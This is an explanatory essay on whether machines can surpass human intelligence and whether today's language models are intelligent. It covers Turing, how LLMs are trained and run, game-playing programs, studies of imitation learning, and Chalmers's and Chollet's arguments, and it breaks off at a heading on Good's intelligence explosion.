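# Can machines become more intelligent than people, and are today's language models intelligent?

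## The two questions, and how a language model works

Artificial intelligence is the field of building machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them. Researchers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about how intelligent such machines could become. Now that chatbots are in everyday use, researchers also argue about how intelligent they already are.

The first question is whether an artificial system of any design could ever exceed human intelligence. The second is whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are intelligent now. An answer to one does not settle the other.

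Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs the company AMI Labs, thinks machines can become more intelligent than people but that today's language models are not intelligent. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. That prediction is only about matching humans, but he also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that the field work towards systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do. He told an audience in April that present systems "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to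 AI* (2026).

Another person can answer yes to both questions, holding that LLMs already have some general intelligence and that later machines will have more than people do. A third might think that LLMs are intelligent, but that all their intelligence comes from human writing and no machine will get far beyond the people it learns from. The oldest of the four positions is to answer no to both, on the grounds that thinking belongs to an immortal soul, so no machine thinks today and none ever will. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described this view in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in order to reject it.

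An argument that LLMs are a dead end leaves open whether other machines could become more intelligent than people, though people often take it to rule that out. LeCun, for example, thinks LLMs won't get anywhere near human intelligence, but his company has raised over a billion dollars to build something he expects to get further.

### Working definitions

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, a survey by Pothos and Widdows (2025), shows that psychologists never settled on one account of intelligence. In 1904, Charles Spearman explained test scores by one general factor plus skills specific to each task. Louis Thurstone instead proposed seven primary abilities, including verbal fluency and spatial visualisation. Raymond Cattell separated fluid ability, which a person uses on a novel problem, from crystallised ability, which rests on knowledge. Cattell's distinction matters for LLMs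 because they hold so much knowledge that an observer may not be able to tell which ability produced a good answer.

A working definition of general intelligence is ability across many kinds of cognitive task, rather than skill at one. Researchers disagree about how much breadth is enough and have proposed several formal measures. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with general intelligence at about the human level, though definitions of this differ too. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. Goldfeder and colleagues sort such definitions by which tasks count and by whether the system must already be able to do them or need only be able to learn them.

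A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost all areas. A system's breadth doesn't determine its level of ability. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in the same article that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. So someone who denies that AGI has arrived may only mean that no machine yet outperforms people at everything.

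Intelligence is a separate question from consciousness and moral status. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, and a machine could solve problems well whether or not it is conscious. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, and a newborn child has moral status even though it can solve very few problems.

### Turing's replacement for the question

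In 1950, Turing argued that if common usage determines what "machine" and "think" mean, an opinion poll could settle whether machines can think, which he considered absurd. He thought the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game to replace it.

In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he has a man take the woman's part, so the machine competes with a human at seeming human, which is roughly what people now mean by the Turing test.

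Because the conversation is typed, the interrogator can't judge by looks or voice, but can ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. He also raised an objection that he called "very strong". A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and lose the game for that reason, just as a man posing as a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing replied only that this need not trouble us if some machine does play well. On his account, then, winning is much stronger evidence that a machine thinks than losing is that it doesn't.

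Turing asked whether there are imaginable computers that would do well in the imitation game, not whether the computers of 1950 would. This is close to the first of the two questions but not identical, because the game has no score for being better than a person. He also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Researchers ran a five-minute test of this kind with LLMs in 2025.

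### How a language model is made and run

One of Turing's sample questions, which asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, can show how an LLM works. His imaginary player pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. The player forgot to carry from the tens to the hundreds. Turing may have included the error deliberately, since he later remarks that a machine in the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose.

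Before an LLM can process the question, software cuts it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list that often has a hundred thousand or more entries. The list includes common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and short runs of digits. Some systems cut long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 34957 becomes 349 and 57, and 70764 becomes 707 and 64. Each token is then converted into a long list of numbers, and these lists are the input to a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current LLMs.

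A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares every position in the text with the positions before it and mixes in relevant information from them. A second operation then processes each position separately. At the top of the stack, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the longer text through the stack again. The number of layers is the same each time, so the next word of a nursery rhyme goes through as many layers as the first digits of the answer to a hard sum. Researchers disagree about whether this limits what transformers can do.

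Split the same way, the right answer is two tokens, 105 and then 721. The first is harder to produce because the thousands alone give 34 + 70 = 104, and only the carry from 957 + 764 = 1721 makes it 105. So the network must carry across a token boundary in a single pass through its layers, before it has produced any later digit of the answer.

Whether it succeeds depends on its weights, the numbers that govern what each layer does. A large model has billions of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them without a programmer writing any of them. The network processes a stretch of text and gives its probabilities for the next token, then an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, by LeCun's estimate in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report of an interview;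 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the text freely available on the internet. Sums in that text mostly have the right answer, so weights that add correctly predict it better than weights that don't. Memorizing sums would not be enough, since there are about eight billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers and ordinary text contains few of them. Turing foresaw machines whose engineers could not satisfactorily describe how they operate because they had built them by largely experimental methods.

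After this first training, a network only continues text. Given Turing's question, it might produce a second exercise, as a page of homework would. Instruction training teaches it to answer instead. LeCun and Manyika describe the usual steps. Experts write answers, and developers train the network on them. People then rate many of the network's outputs, and further training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more probable. A computer can do the rating for programs, proofs and sums. In reinforcement learning on such problems, the model might make many attempts at 34957 + 70764. A checker rewards the attempts that end in 105721, and training adjusts the weights to make the steps that led to that answer more probable.

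A language model often writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. To add 34,957 and 70,764, it might write that 957 and 764 make 1721, that 1 carries over, and that 34, 70 and 1 make 105. Each line becomes part of the input for the next pass, so later passes can use what earlier ones worked out, and a longer chain means more computation on the problem. LeCun, interviewed by the investor Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, called this a "very, very inefficient way" to make such systems approach reasoning.

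A model can also leave the arithmetic to a tool. The software around the model, called the harness, lists a calculator in the prompt as an available tool. The model writes a request in a specified format, and the harness runs the calculation and inserts the result, 105721, into the text. The model then continues from there. A harness may also keep notes between sessions, or collect many attempts and use a second network to choose the best.

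The weights stay fixed after training ends. If a user corrects a wrong sum, the correction becomes part of the text the model is processing but doesn't change the weights. The next conversation starts with no record of the correction unless the harness has saved one.

Some of the disagreement over the second question therefore arises because people use "today's language models" to mean different systems. LeCun directs much of his criticism at what he calls a "pure LLM", and he grants that systems that generate many candidates and select among them are no longer pure. People who find a chatbot intelligent have usually used the network together with its chain of thought and its tools.

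### Who holds what

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. Erika Johnson, who summarised the article for the University of California, lists its three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation and literacy, expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and his co-authors hold that leading LLMs meet the first two, and that AGI does not require the third because few humans meet it either. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already announced the arrival of AGI in 2023. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent.

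In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and two colleagues reply that people who make such claims mistake high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world. LeCun argues that text alone will never produce human-level AI. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, taking in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve. That makes roughly 100 terabytes, as much as all the text that a large model trains on. But these are raw bytes, and most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, so the comparison gives only a loose idea of how much there is to learn from either source. Pothos and Widdows stand between the camps. They think that chatbots can cover the traditional notions of intelligence, and they trace the remaining limits to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of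 awareness.

Some sceptics about LLMs are optimists on the first question. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made AGI a research goal when it was unfashionable, finds that Astra lacks a creative spark, yet he calls the human level "an arbitrary point" and expects machines to pass it. LeCun expects machines to reach that level but disagrees with the LLM companies about how and when. He thinks that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path. Those who say that no machine will ever reach the human level need an argument that covers every possible design. In 1950 Turing answered one such argument, which drew on Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems.

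## Why a made thing can be more capable than its maker

One old argument holds that people cannot build any machine more intelligent than themselves, because makers cannot put into a thing more than they have. Descartes relied on a similar principle in 1641, when he wrote that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. The same reasoning fails for strength, since a crane can lift far more than the engineers who designed it. It is more tempting for intelligence, because the builder of a thinking machine seems to have to do the thinking first.

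### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a set of notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She wanted to check exaggerated ideas of its powers, but she expected it to beat people at some things. Of about 295 coefficients that astronomers had calculated for the Moon's motion, only 101 agreed exactly, and she thought the engine would remove such errors. She also pointed out that the engine could solve problems that nobody had solved before, as long as people knew which operations to order.

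Turing turned Lovelace's remark into a stronger objection to thinking machines, that a machine can only do what we tell it to. He first replied that Lovelace had lacked evidence of learning machines, but that this didn't show they were impossible. The Analytical Engine was also universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can think for itself, a suitably programmed Analytical Engine with enough storage and speed could have done so too.

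A variant of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated hastily what they would do. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act of his own, and replied that the same is true when a person or a book surprises us. Surprise is weak evidence, though, since a faulty machine can also surprise us. More usefully, Turing thought the objection rested on a mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Someone can write down the axioms of geometry without knowing the theorems, or write a program without knowing what it will output. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to work out from its answers what it would do with a new number.

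Turing also proposed a way to build a machine without knowing in advance everything it would know. He estimated that about sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, would need fifty years to write an adult mind by hand. He suggested writing a child's mind instead and educating it. The education could include reward and punishment signals, which would make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. Turing had tried this with one simple machine and taught it a few things, though he didn't consider the experiment a real success. He also noted that the information a pupil gets from rewards and punishments can't exceed the number of signals, so it needs other channels, such as language.

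### Ashby's chess player

In 1952 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked on the theory of self-regulating machines, published a paper titled "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" A February 1950 article in Scientific American, which the magazine has reprinted as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), had already acknowledged that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer".

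Ashby thought a machine could be more intelligent than its designer, and his argument rested on selection among variations. An editor's introduction to his papers, which accompanies Ashby (1956), explains the reasoning. Generating moves, answers or actions is easy, but selecting the right ones is hard. A designer can write a program that does the selecting, so to the extent that intelligence consists of selection, a machine can have more of it than its designer.

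An engineer can open a safe whose combination nobody remembers by building a device that tries every combination and stops when the door opens. The engineer doesn't need to know the combination, because the device needs only a way to produce candidates and a test for the right one. In chess, the rules provide the test because they determine who has won. Ashby's argument is weaker where nobody can say what a good result would look like, or where it takes years to find out whether a result is good.

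### Search

The most direct way to apply a test is to look ahead. A chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, until it reaches a set depth. It scores each final position and works backwards, assuming each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose move A allows replies that lead to scores of +5 and −3, while move B allows replies that lead to +1 and +2. The opponent would answer A with the reply that leads to −3, so the program plays B, which guarantees at least +1.

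A typical chess position has around 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means examining about 1.5 million lines of play. A programmer who writes this search understands every step of it but could not carry it out during a game.

No machine can search chess to the end, however. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, noted in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that game-playing machines must stop early and judge positions by rules of thumb, much as expert but limited human players do. IBM's Deep Blue combined search with rules of thumb supplied by people, and in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which nobody on the team that built it could have done. A defender of the old principle could say that the machine's skill came from people because the rules did, but it played better than the people who supplied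 them.

### Learning from outcomes

A program can also improve its own rules of thumb. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in 1959 that with eight or ten hours of play, a computer could learn to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program.

Samuel's program scored a position by adding up terms, such as the advantage in pieces, each multiplied by a weight. He supplied a list of terms that he thought might matter, but the program had to work out how much each should count, and whether it should count for or against. To do this, it looked several moves ahead and compared the score it found there with its score for the current position. If the position turned out worse than it had looked, the program lowered the weights on the terms that had made it look good. One copy of the program adjusted its weights this way while it played against a copy whose weights stayed fixed.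 When the learning copy won, the other copy took over its weights. The program came to outplay Samuel, though it never reached championship level.

Samuel still had to think of the terms. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, built in 2017 to play the board game Go, didn't need people to supply them. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had started by learning from a large stock of human games and then beaten the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo Zero began with the rules and random weights, and played only against itself. At each turn, its network gave a probability to every legal move and estimated who would win. A search used these numbers to explore possible continuations, and usually settled on a better move than the network's first choice. Training then shifted the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimates towards the actual result, so the next game's search started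 from a better network.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky contrasts this with people, who learn Go by studying a vast record of past games and growing up playing against masters. He doubts that even the most talented person, reinventing the game alone, could win a match against a professional of the lowest rank. AlphaGo Zero's designers couldn't have passed on a champion's skill because they didn't have it, and they gave the program no human games to copy.

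### Pooling imperfect teachers

Language models begin by imitating people, but a system that only imitates can still do better than the best person it copies. One way is to combine several people's answers. Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. A majority vote is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single adviser. With five such advisers, it is right 68.3% of the time.

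If all three advisers take their answers from the same newspaper, they are right and wrong together, and the vote is right 60% of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each adviser is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three independent advisers is right 35.2% of the time.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can gain in this way from imitation alone. They took about a billion human games from the chess site Lichess and trained transformers with 50 million weights to predict the next character in a game's written record. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500, the rating Lichess assigns to new players. The researchers never gave the models a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels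 of strength. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player they had learned from, but only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how the software picks moves from a model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the software picks each move with the probability the model gives it. Lower temperatures favour the most likely move. If a model gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, then at a temperature of one half the software squares these and rescales them to about 81%, 14% and 5%. Near zero, it nearly always plays the most likely move.

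Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that exactly reproduces its teachers' mix of moves cannot beat the best teacher. It plays as well as the teachers do on average, because it copies their blunders as often as they make them. But if different players blunder in different ways, the good move gets the most probability, and a low temperature, which makes the model favor its most probable move, works like a majority vote. This can help even with a single teacher. If a player usually finds the best move and otherwise plays at random, a model that always picks that player's most frequent move will outplay the player.

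The researchers scored moves with Stockfish to find where the gain came from. Over 100 games by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature raised its average estimated chance of winning per move from 37.80% to 39.95%. The gains were relatively large in a few positions, which fits the idea that the vote mostly removes the occasional serious blunder.

The 1500 model did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not varied enough. They reason that random mistakes may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between 1500 and 2000, because stronger players know things that weaker ones don't. They found that players' choices varied least in the 1500 data. However, they could only measure positions that occur often, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, and three datasets are weak evidence of a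 cause. Still, the result agrees with the arithmetic of the newspaper readers, because when most players at a certain level make the same mistake in a position, that mistake is the most likely move.

The experiment shows that an imitator can outplay everyone it imitates, but the model did so by making fewer mistakes, not by finding ideas that were missing from the games. Zhang and colleagues say the result is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this reduction of mistakes skill denoising and distinguish it from two other modes. In skill selection, a model draws on whichever source is competent to answer the question. In skill generalisation, it combines what it has learned to answer questions that none of its sources could. Abreu and colleagues study all three with simulated experts,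 each of whom knows part of a network of facts, and find that several kinds of diversity in the training data help a model surpass its sources.

People pool their abilities less easily than these calculations suggest. MIRI's reply cites a game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes this to how little information passes between brains through speech. One game is weak evidence, but it gives a reason to think that a single system could sometimes outdo a large group of people even if it had less computing power than all their brains combined.

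### Are these only narrow skills?

Most of these examples are games, and all of them involve narrow skills. They still refute the principle that a made thing can never be more capable than its maker, because that principle covers every skill. But they don't show that a machine can exceed people in general intelligence. Someone could still hold that a made thing can surpass its maker in particular skills but not in the ability to deal with whatever comes along.

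In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) reviewed half a century of attempts to build a program that would go on improving itself, all of which had stalled at a disappointing level. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area that someone had defined in advance, while general programs "learned" only when a person programmed them. Many researchers concluded that unlimited self-improvement was impossible and called the idea the bootstrap fallacy. Hall accepted that the attempts had failed, but thought this showed the limits of the programs people had tried, not of all possible programs. LLMs have since blurred his division between programs that learn and programs that are general, because a single training process teaches them something about almost every subject. They don't yet show that such a process can continue without limit.

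François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a more general argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He was attacking the statistician I. J. Good's idea from the 1960s that intelligent machines would design ever more intelligent ones. Chollet claimed that no intelligent entity had ever designed anything smarter than itself. Not one of billions of human brains, he argued, had done it alone.

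This is hard to dispute as a record of the past, but it doesn't follow that nobody can do it. In 1900, someone could have used the same kind of count to conclude that people couldn't build an aeroplane. The requirement that one brain do it alone also excludes most of what engineers make, since no one person could build a modern airliner from raw materials either.

Chollet accepts much of this. In passages that MIRI's reply quotes, he writes that civilisation as a whole may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than any single human. He denies only that those machines could then design something greater than themselves, "no more than any of us can". He expects machines to contribute to progress at the usual pace, which he considers linear, as Mind Matters (2018) also reports. So his essay is about how fast machines might improve one another, and it allows that they could become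 more intelligent than a person.

He also argues, partly from the "no free lunch" theorem, that there is no such thing as general intelligence to increase. The theorem states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replies that most of those possible problems have no pattern, whereas the world is full of patterns. He compares ways of predicting coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% works for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession doesn't assume a particular bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being heads. Four heads in a row bring that to 5/6, and after a few hundred tosses it predicts the 73% coin about as well as the first rule does, and most other coins far better. A person can also notice that a sequence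 repeats heads, tails, tails. Each of these methods copes with more kinds of coin than the one before, so it makes sense to call one more general than another, even if none is good at everything.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Chollet on his blog, *Windows on Theory*. He agreed that intelligence alone has rarely given individuals great influence, but disagreed about the pace of progress. He argued that if someone could simulate average humans in greater numbers and at higher speed, scientific discovery would accelerate. Science already accelerates, he argued, because people use its results to get further results. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Barak doesn't directly answer the claim that nothing has designed anything smarter than itself. But his example makes that claim matter less, because a group can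 become more capable than its founders even if none of its members is cleverer than they were.

Hall thought the optimists' most convincing argument was a similar one. Individual scientists forget, grow old and die, but the scientific community keeps what they found and has no obvious limit on what it can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, he reasoned, they can build one that works like the scientific community. But the argument assumes that people can build a human-level machine, and neither AlphaGo Zero nor the chess imitators show that they can.

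Another difficulty is that success at many tasks is hard to test. A program can find out within minutes whether it has won a game of Go, and a computer can check a mathematical proof, which helps explain why language models have been able to produce new mathematics. There is no comparable test of whether a person has raised a child well or chosen the right scientific question, and the answer may take decades to arrive. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between learning Go and learning to reason well, and asks anyone who believes in one to say where it lies. The lack of a quick and reliable test is a good candidate for that line. It would make general ability slower and harder to train than Go, but people also learn without such a test, so its absence alone is no reason for machines to stop at the human level.

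## The case that nothing stops machines at the human level

The main argument that machines can exceed people in general intelligence starts from the human brain rather than from programs that win at games:

1. Human brains are physical systems, and they produce human intelligence.
2. People can reproduce what a brain does, either by computing it or by building something in another material that does the same work.
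3. Evolution did not make the human brain as intelligent as a physical system can be.
4. So artificial systems can match human intelligence, and they can exceed it.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, gave a much shorter version of this argument at a University of Toronto graduation ceremony in June 2025. He predicted that AI will one day do everything people can do, because "the brain is a biological computer" and a digital computer should be able to do the same things (extract in Shimabukuro, 2025). This is a reason to expect machines to match people, but expecting them to surpass people also requires the claim about evolution. The argument also won't persuade anyone who doubts that the brain is a computer.

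### The brain as an existence proof

An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving an example of it. AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, uses the whole human population as its example. Together, people can do any task as well as the most proficient person, and each additional task requires only that person's labour. AI Impacts points out that a single brain is a poor example, because nobody can do every job as well as the best person at it. If a brain only has room for one career's worth of knowledge, a machine that could do every career might have to be much larger and more expensive than a brain.

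Something can also be possible but beyond people's ability to build. The water in Niagara Falls moved in one exact pattern over the last ten minutes, but people may never be able to reproduce it. Nobody could write usable instructions for that pattern, and tiny errors would soon grow into large differences. AI Impacts thinks neither problem applies to intelligence. One reason to agree is that billions of brains differ in their details and nearly all of them produce human intelligence, so a builder doesn't have to match one exact arrangement.

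### The physical Church-Turing principle

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a limit on what anyone can calculate by following rules. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a universal machine of this kind can compute every function that people would naturally regard as computable. The thesis is usually read as a claim about methods of calculation, which leaves open whether a physical object, such as a brain, might do something that no such method can.

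In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed a stronger principle that also covers physical objects. According to this principle, a single universal machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that could exist. A simulation is perfect in his sense if no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original. So if the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a universal machine could respond to any input with the same probabilities as a brain.

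Deutsch presents his principle as a claim about nature, which could be false. Logic doesn't rule out a device that takes any computer program and reports, within a fixed time, whether the program will ever stop. Turing proved that no Turing machine can do this for all programs. If physicists had a theory that predicted such a device, they could test it by running programs on an ordinary computer. If the device reported that a program would never stop, and the program then stopped, that would refute the theory. Deutsch compares his principle to the conservation of energy, which no single observation could contradict but which gains support when every well-tested theory obeys it.

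Turing's machine doesn't satisfy the principle in classical physics, because classical quantities vary continuously and a machine that works with separate symbols can only approximate them. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and argued that it satisfies the principle, given what physicists know about the interactions in nature. It can do some tasks faster than a Turing machine, but both can compute the same functions of whole numbers.

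A simulated brain probably doesn't need to match the original in every detail to have the same abilities. Real brains keep working through small changes in temperature and chemistry. For example, a person can still do algebra after drinking a cup of coffee.

The principle also sets no limit on the time or memory a simulation may need. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects that real computers have limited memory and time. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) concludes that the only way to get very human-like thought is to run it on very human-like tissue. He is right that a simulation could take a century to produce one second of thought and still satisfy Deutsch's principle. But brains think in real time, so at least one kind of physical system can think quickly, and engineers could try to copy how brains work without simulating every molecule. Kelly also expects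 large silicon systems to think in unhuman ways, but they could still think better than people.

The claim that people can reproduce what a brain does could be true even if ordinary computers can't do it. Roger Penrose believes that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. He still regards those processes as physical, so the philosopher David Chalmers replies in *The Singularity* (2010) that people could build an artificial system that uses them too. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith challenge the physical argument differently, by denying that anyone could model a system as complex as the brain well enough to reproduce what it does.

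### Chalmers's argument in steps

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, and that AI will lead to AI+ and AI+ to AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. His argument applies only if no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

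Chalmers has two arguments that there will be AI. One, the emulation argument, is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves, and that such a simulation would be AI. He measures intelligence by behaviour here, so he doesn't need to settle whether the simulation would be conscious. A critic could still hold that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain in a way that nobody can simulate. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical. He sees little evidence for the critic's stronger claim, but he doesn't regard the matter as completely settled.

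The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers admits that evolution may have needed enormous luck. Our existence can't show how much luck it needed, because any species that asks the question must live on a planet where evolution succeeded. The argument is therefore weaker evidence that people will build AI than it first appears, although it supports the claim that intelligence can arise without a designer.

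Whether machines will stop at the human level depends mostly on the step from AI to AI+. Chalmers argues that people will produce AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but there is no obvious way to improve the method to get more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain won't be more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks much more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

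However, engineers might improve a method for years and then find that it stalls. A method that relied entirely on imitating people might stall near the human level, as one of the chess imitators did at the level of its players. Learning from results, as AlphaGo Zero did, avoids this problem. Chalmers also replies that even a method that can't be extended would help people find one that can. For example, many emulated brains on fast hardware could work on the problem together.

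Chalmers thinks it unlikely that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to build intelligent systems happens to run out at our own level. Human intelligence evolved in a species whose brains had to run on the energy in its food and whose babies' heads had to fit through the birth canal. Machines have neither constraint, so it would be a strange coincidence if their limit fell in the same place. AISafety.info, an educational website, describes humans as just the first generally intelligent system that worked.

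### Where machines have room to improve

A faster system does the same thinking in less time. A larger one has more memory, knowledge or workers. A better thinker solves problems that the old system couldn't have solved with any realistic amount of time or help. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. A student given a week for a one-hour exam will probably score higher, but may still never find the idea needed to answer the hardest question.

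The speed figures below come from a summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts quotes. The figure for web pages is Kelly's. The number of connections in the brain is Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, from an interview with Scott Pelley that Digital Scholarship reposted.

| Feature | Human brain | Machine | What the machine gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of components | Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second | Processors run at about 2 billion cycles a second, some ten million times faster | Speed |
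| Speed of signals | Some hundreds of metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second by light, about a million times faster | Speed, and room for larger systems without long delays |
| Size | Must fit in a skull; about 100 trillion connections | Can fill a warehouse | Quantity; better thinking if larger networks find better methods |
| Memory | Forgets, and takes years to fill | A search engine can store every word on six billion web pages | Mostly quantity |
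| Copying | Each new person needs years of education | A copy starts with everything the original learned | Quantity |
| Editing | People can hardly alter their own brains directly | Engineers can change the program or weights and test the result | Better thinking, if they can find the right changes |

A machine that thought like a person but a million times faster would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. AISafety.info notes that it would need a million times as much computation per second as one running at human speed. The ten-million-fold figure is easy to misread because it compares single components. A brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once, while a language model needs a huge number of processor cycles to produce one token.

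Editing is the most direct route to better thinking, but it is the hardest advantage to quantify. Speed and quantity can also lead to better answers through the kind of selection Ashby described, but only when the answers can be reliably tested.

### What copies can share

Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks that copying gives machines their most important advantage. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he explains that digital computers can run exactly the same model on different hardware. Thousands of copies can each learn from different data and then average the changes to their weights. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 in two copies. One copy's data would raise it by 0.04, and the other's would lower it by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51. Doing this for every weight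 gives each copy some of what the other learned.

People can't share knowledge by copying connections from one brain to another, because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher has to put knowledge into words, and a pupil has to work out from those words which connections to change. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share what they have learned. He told an audience in 2025 that this makes them millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*.

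This kind of averaging happens during training, while the weights can still change, so two chatbots don't pool what they learn from their users each day. Hinton also moves rather quickly from knowledge to intelligence. He told Pelley that chatbots know far more than a person, though they have only about a hundredth as many connections, and he took this to suggest that they have a better way of getting knowledge into those connections. They may well store more per connection, but they also read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime. The comparison doesn't show that they learn more from each page or would do better on a novel problem.

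### Good's intelligence explosion

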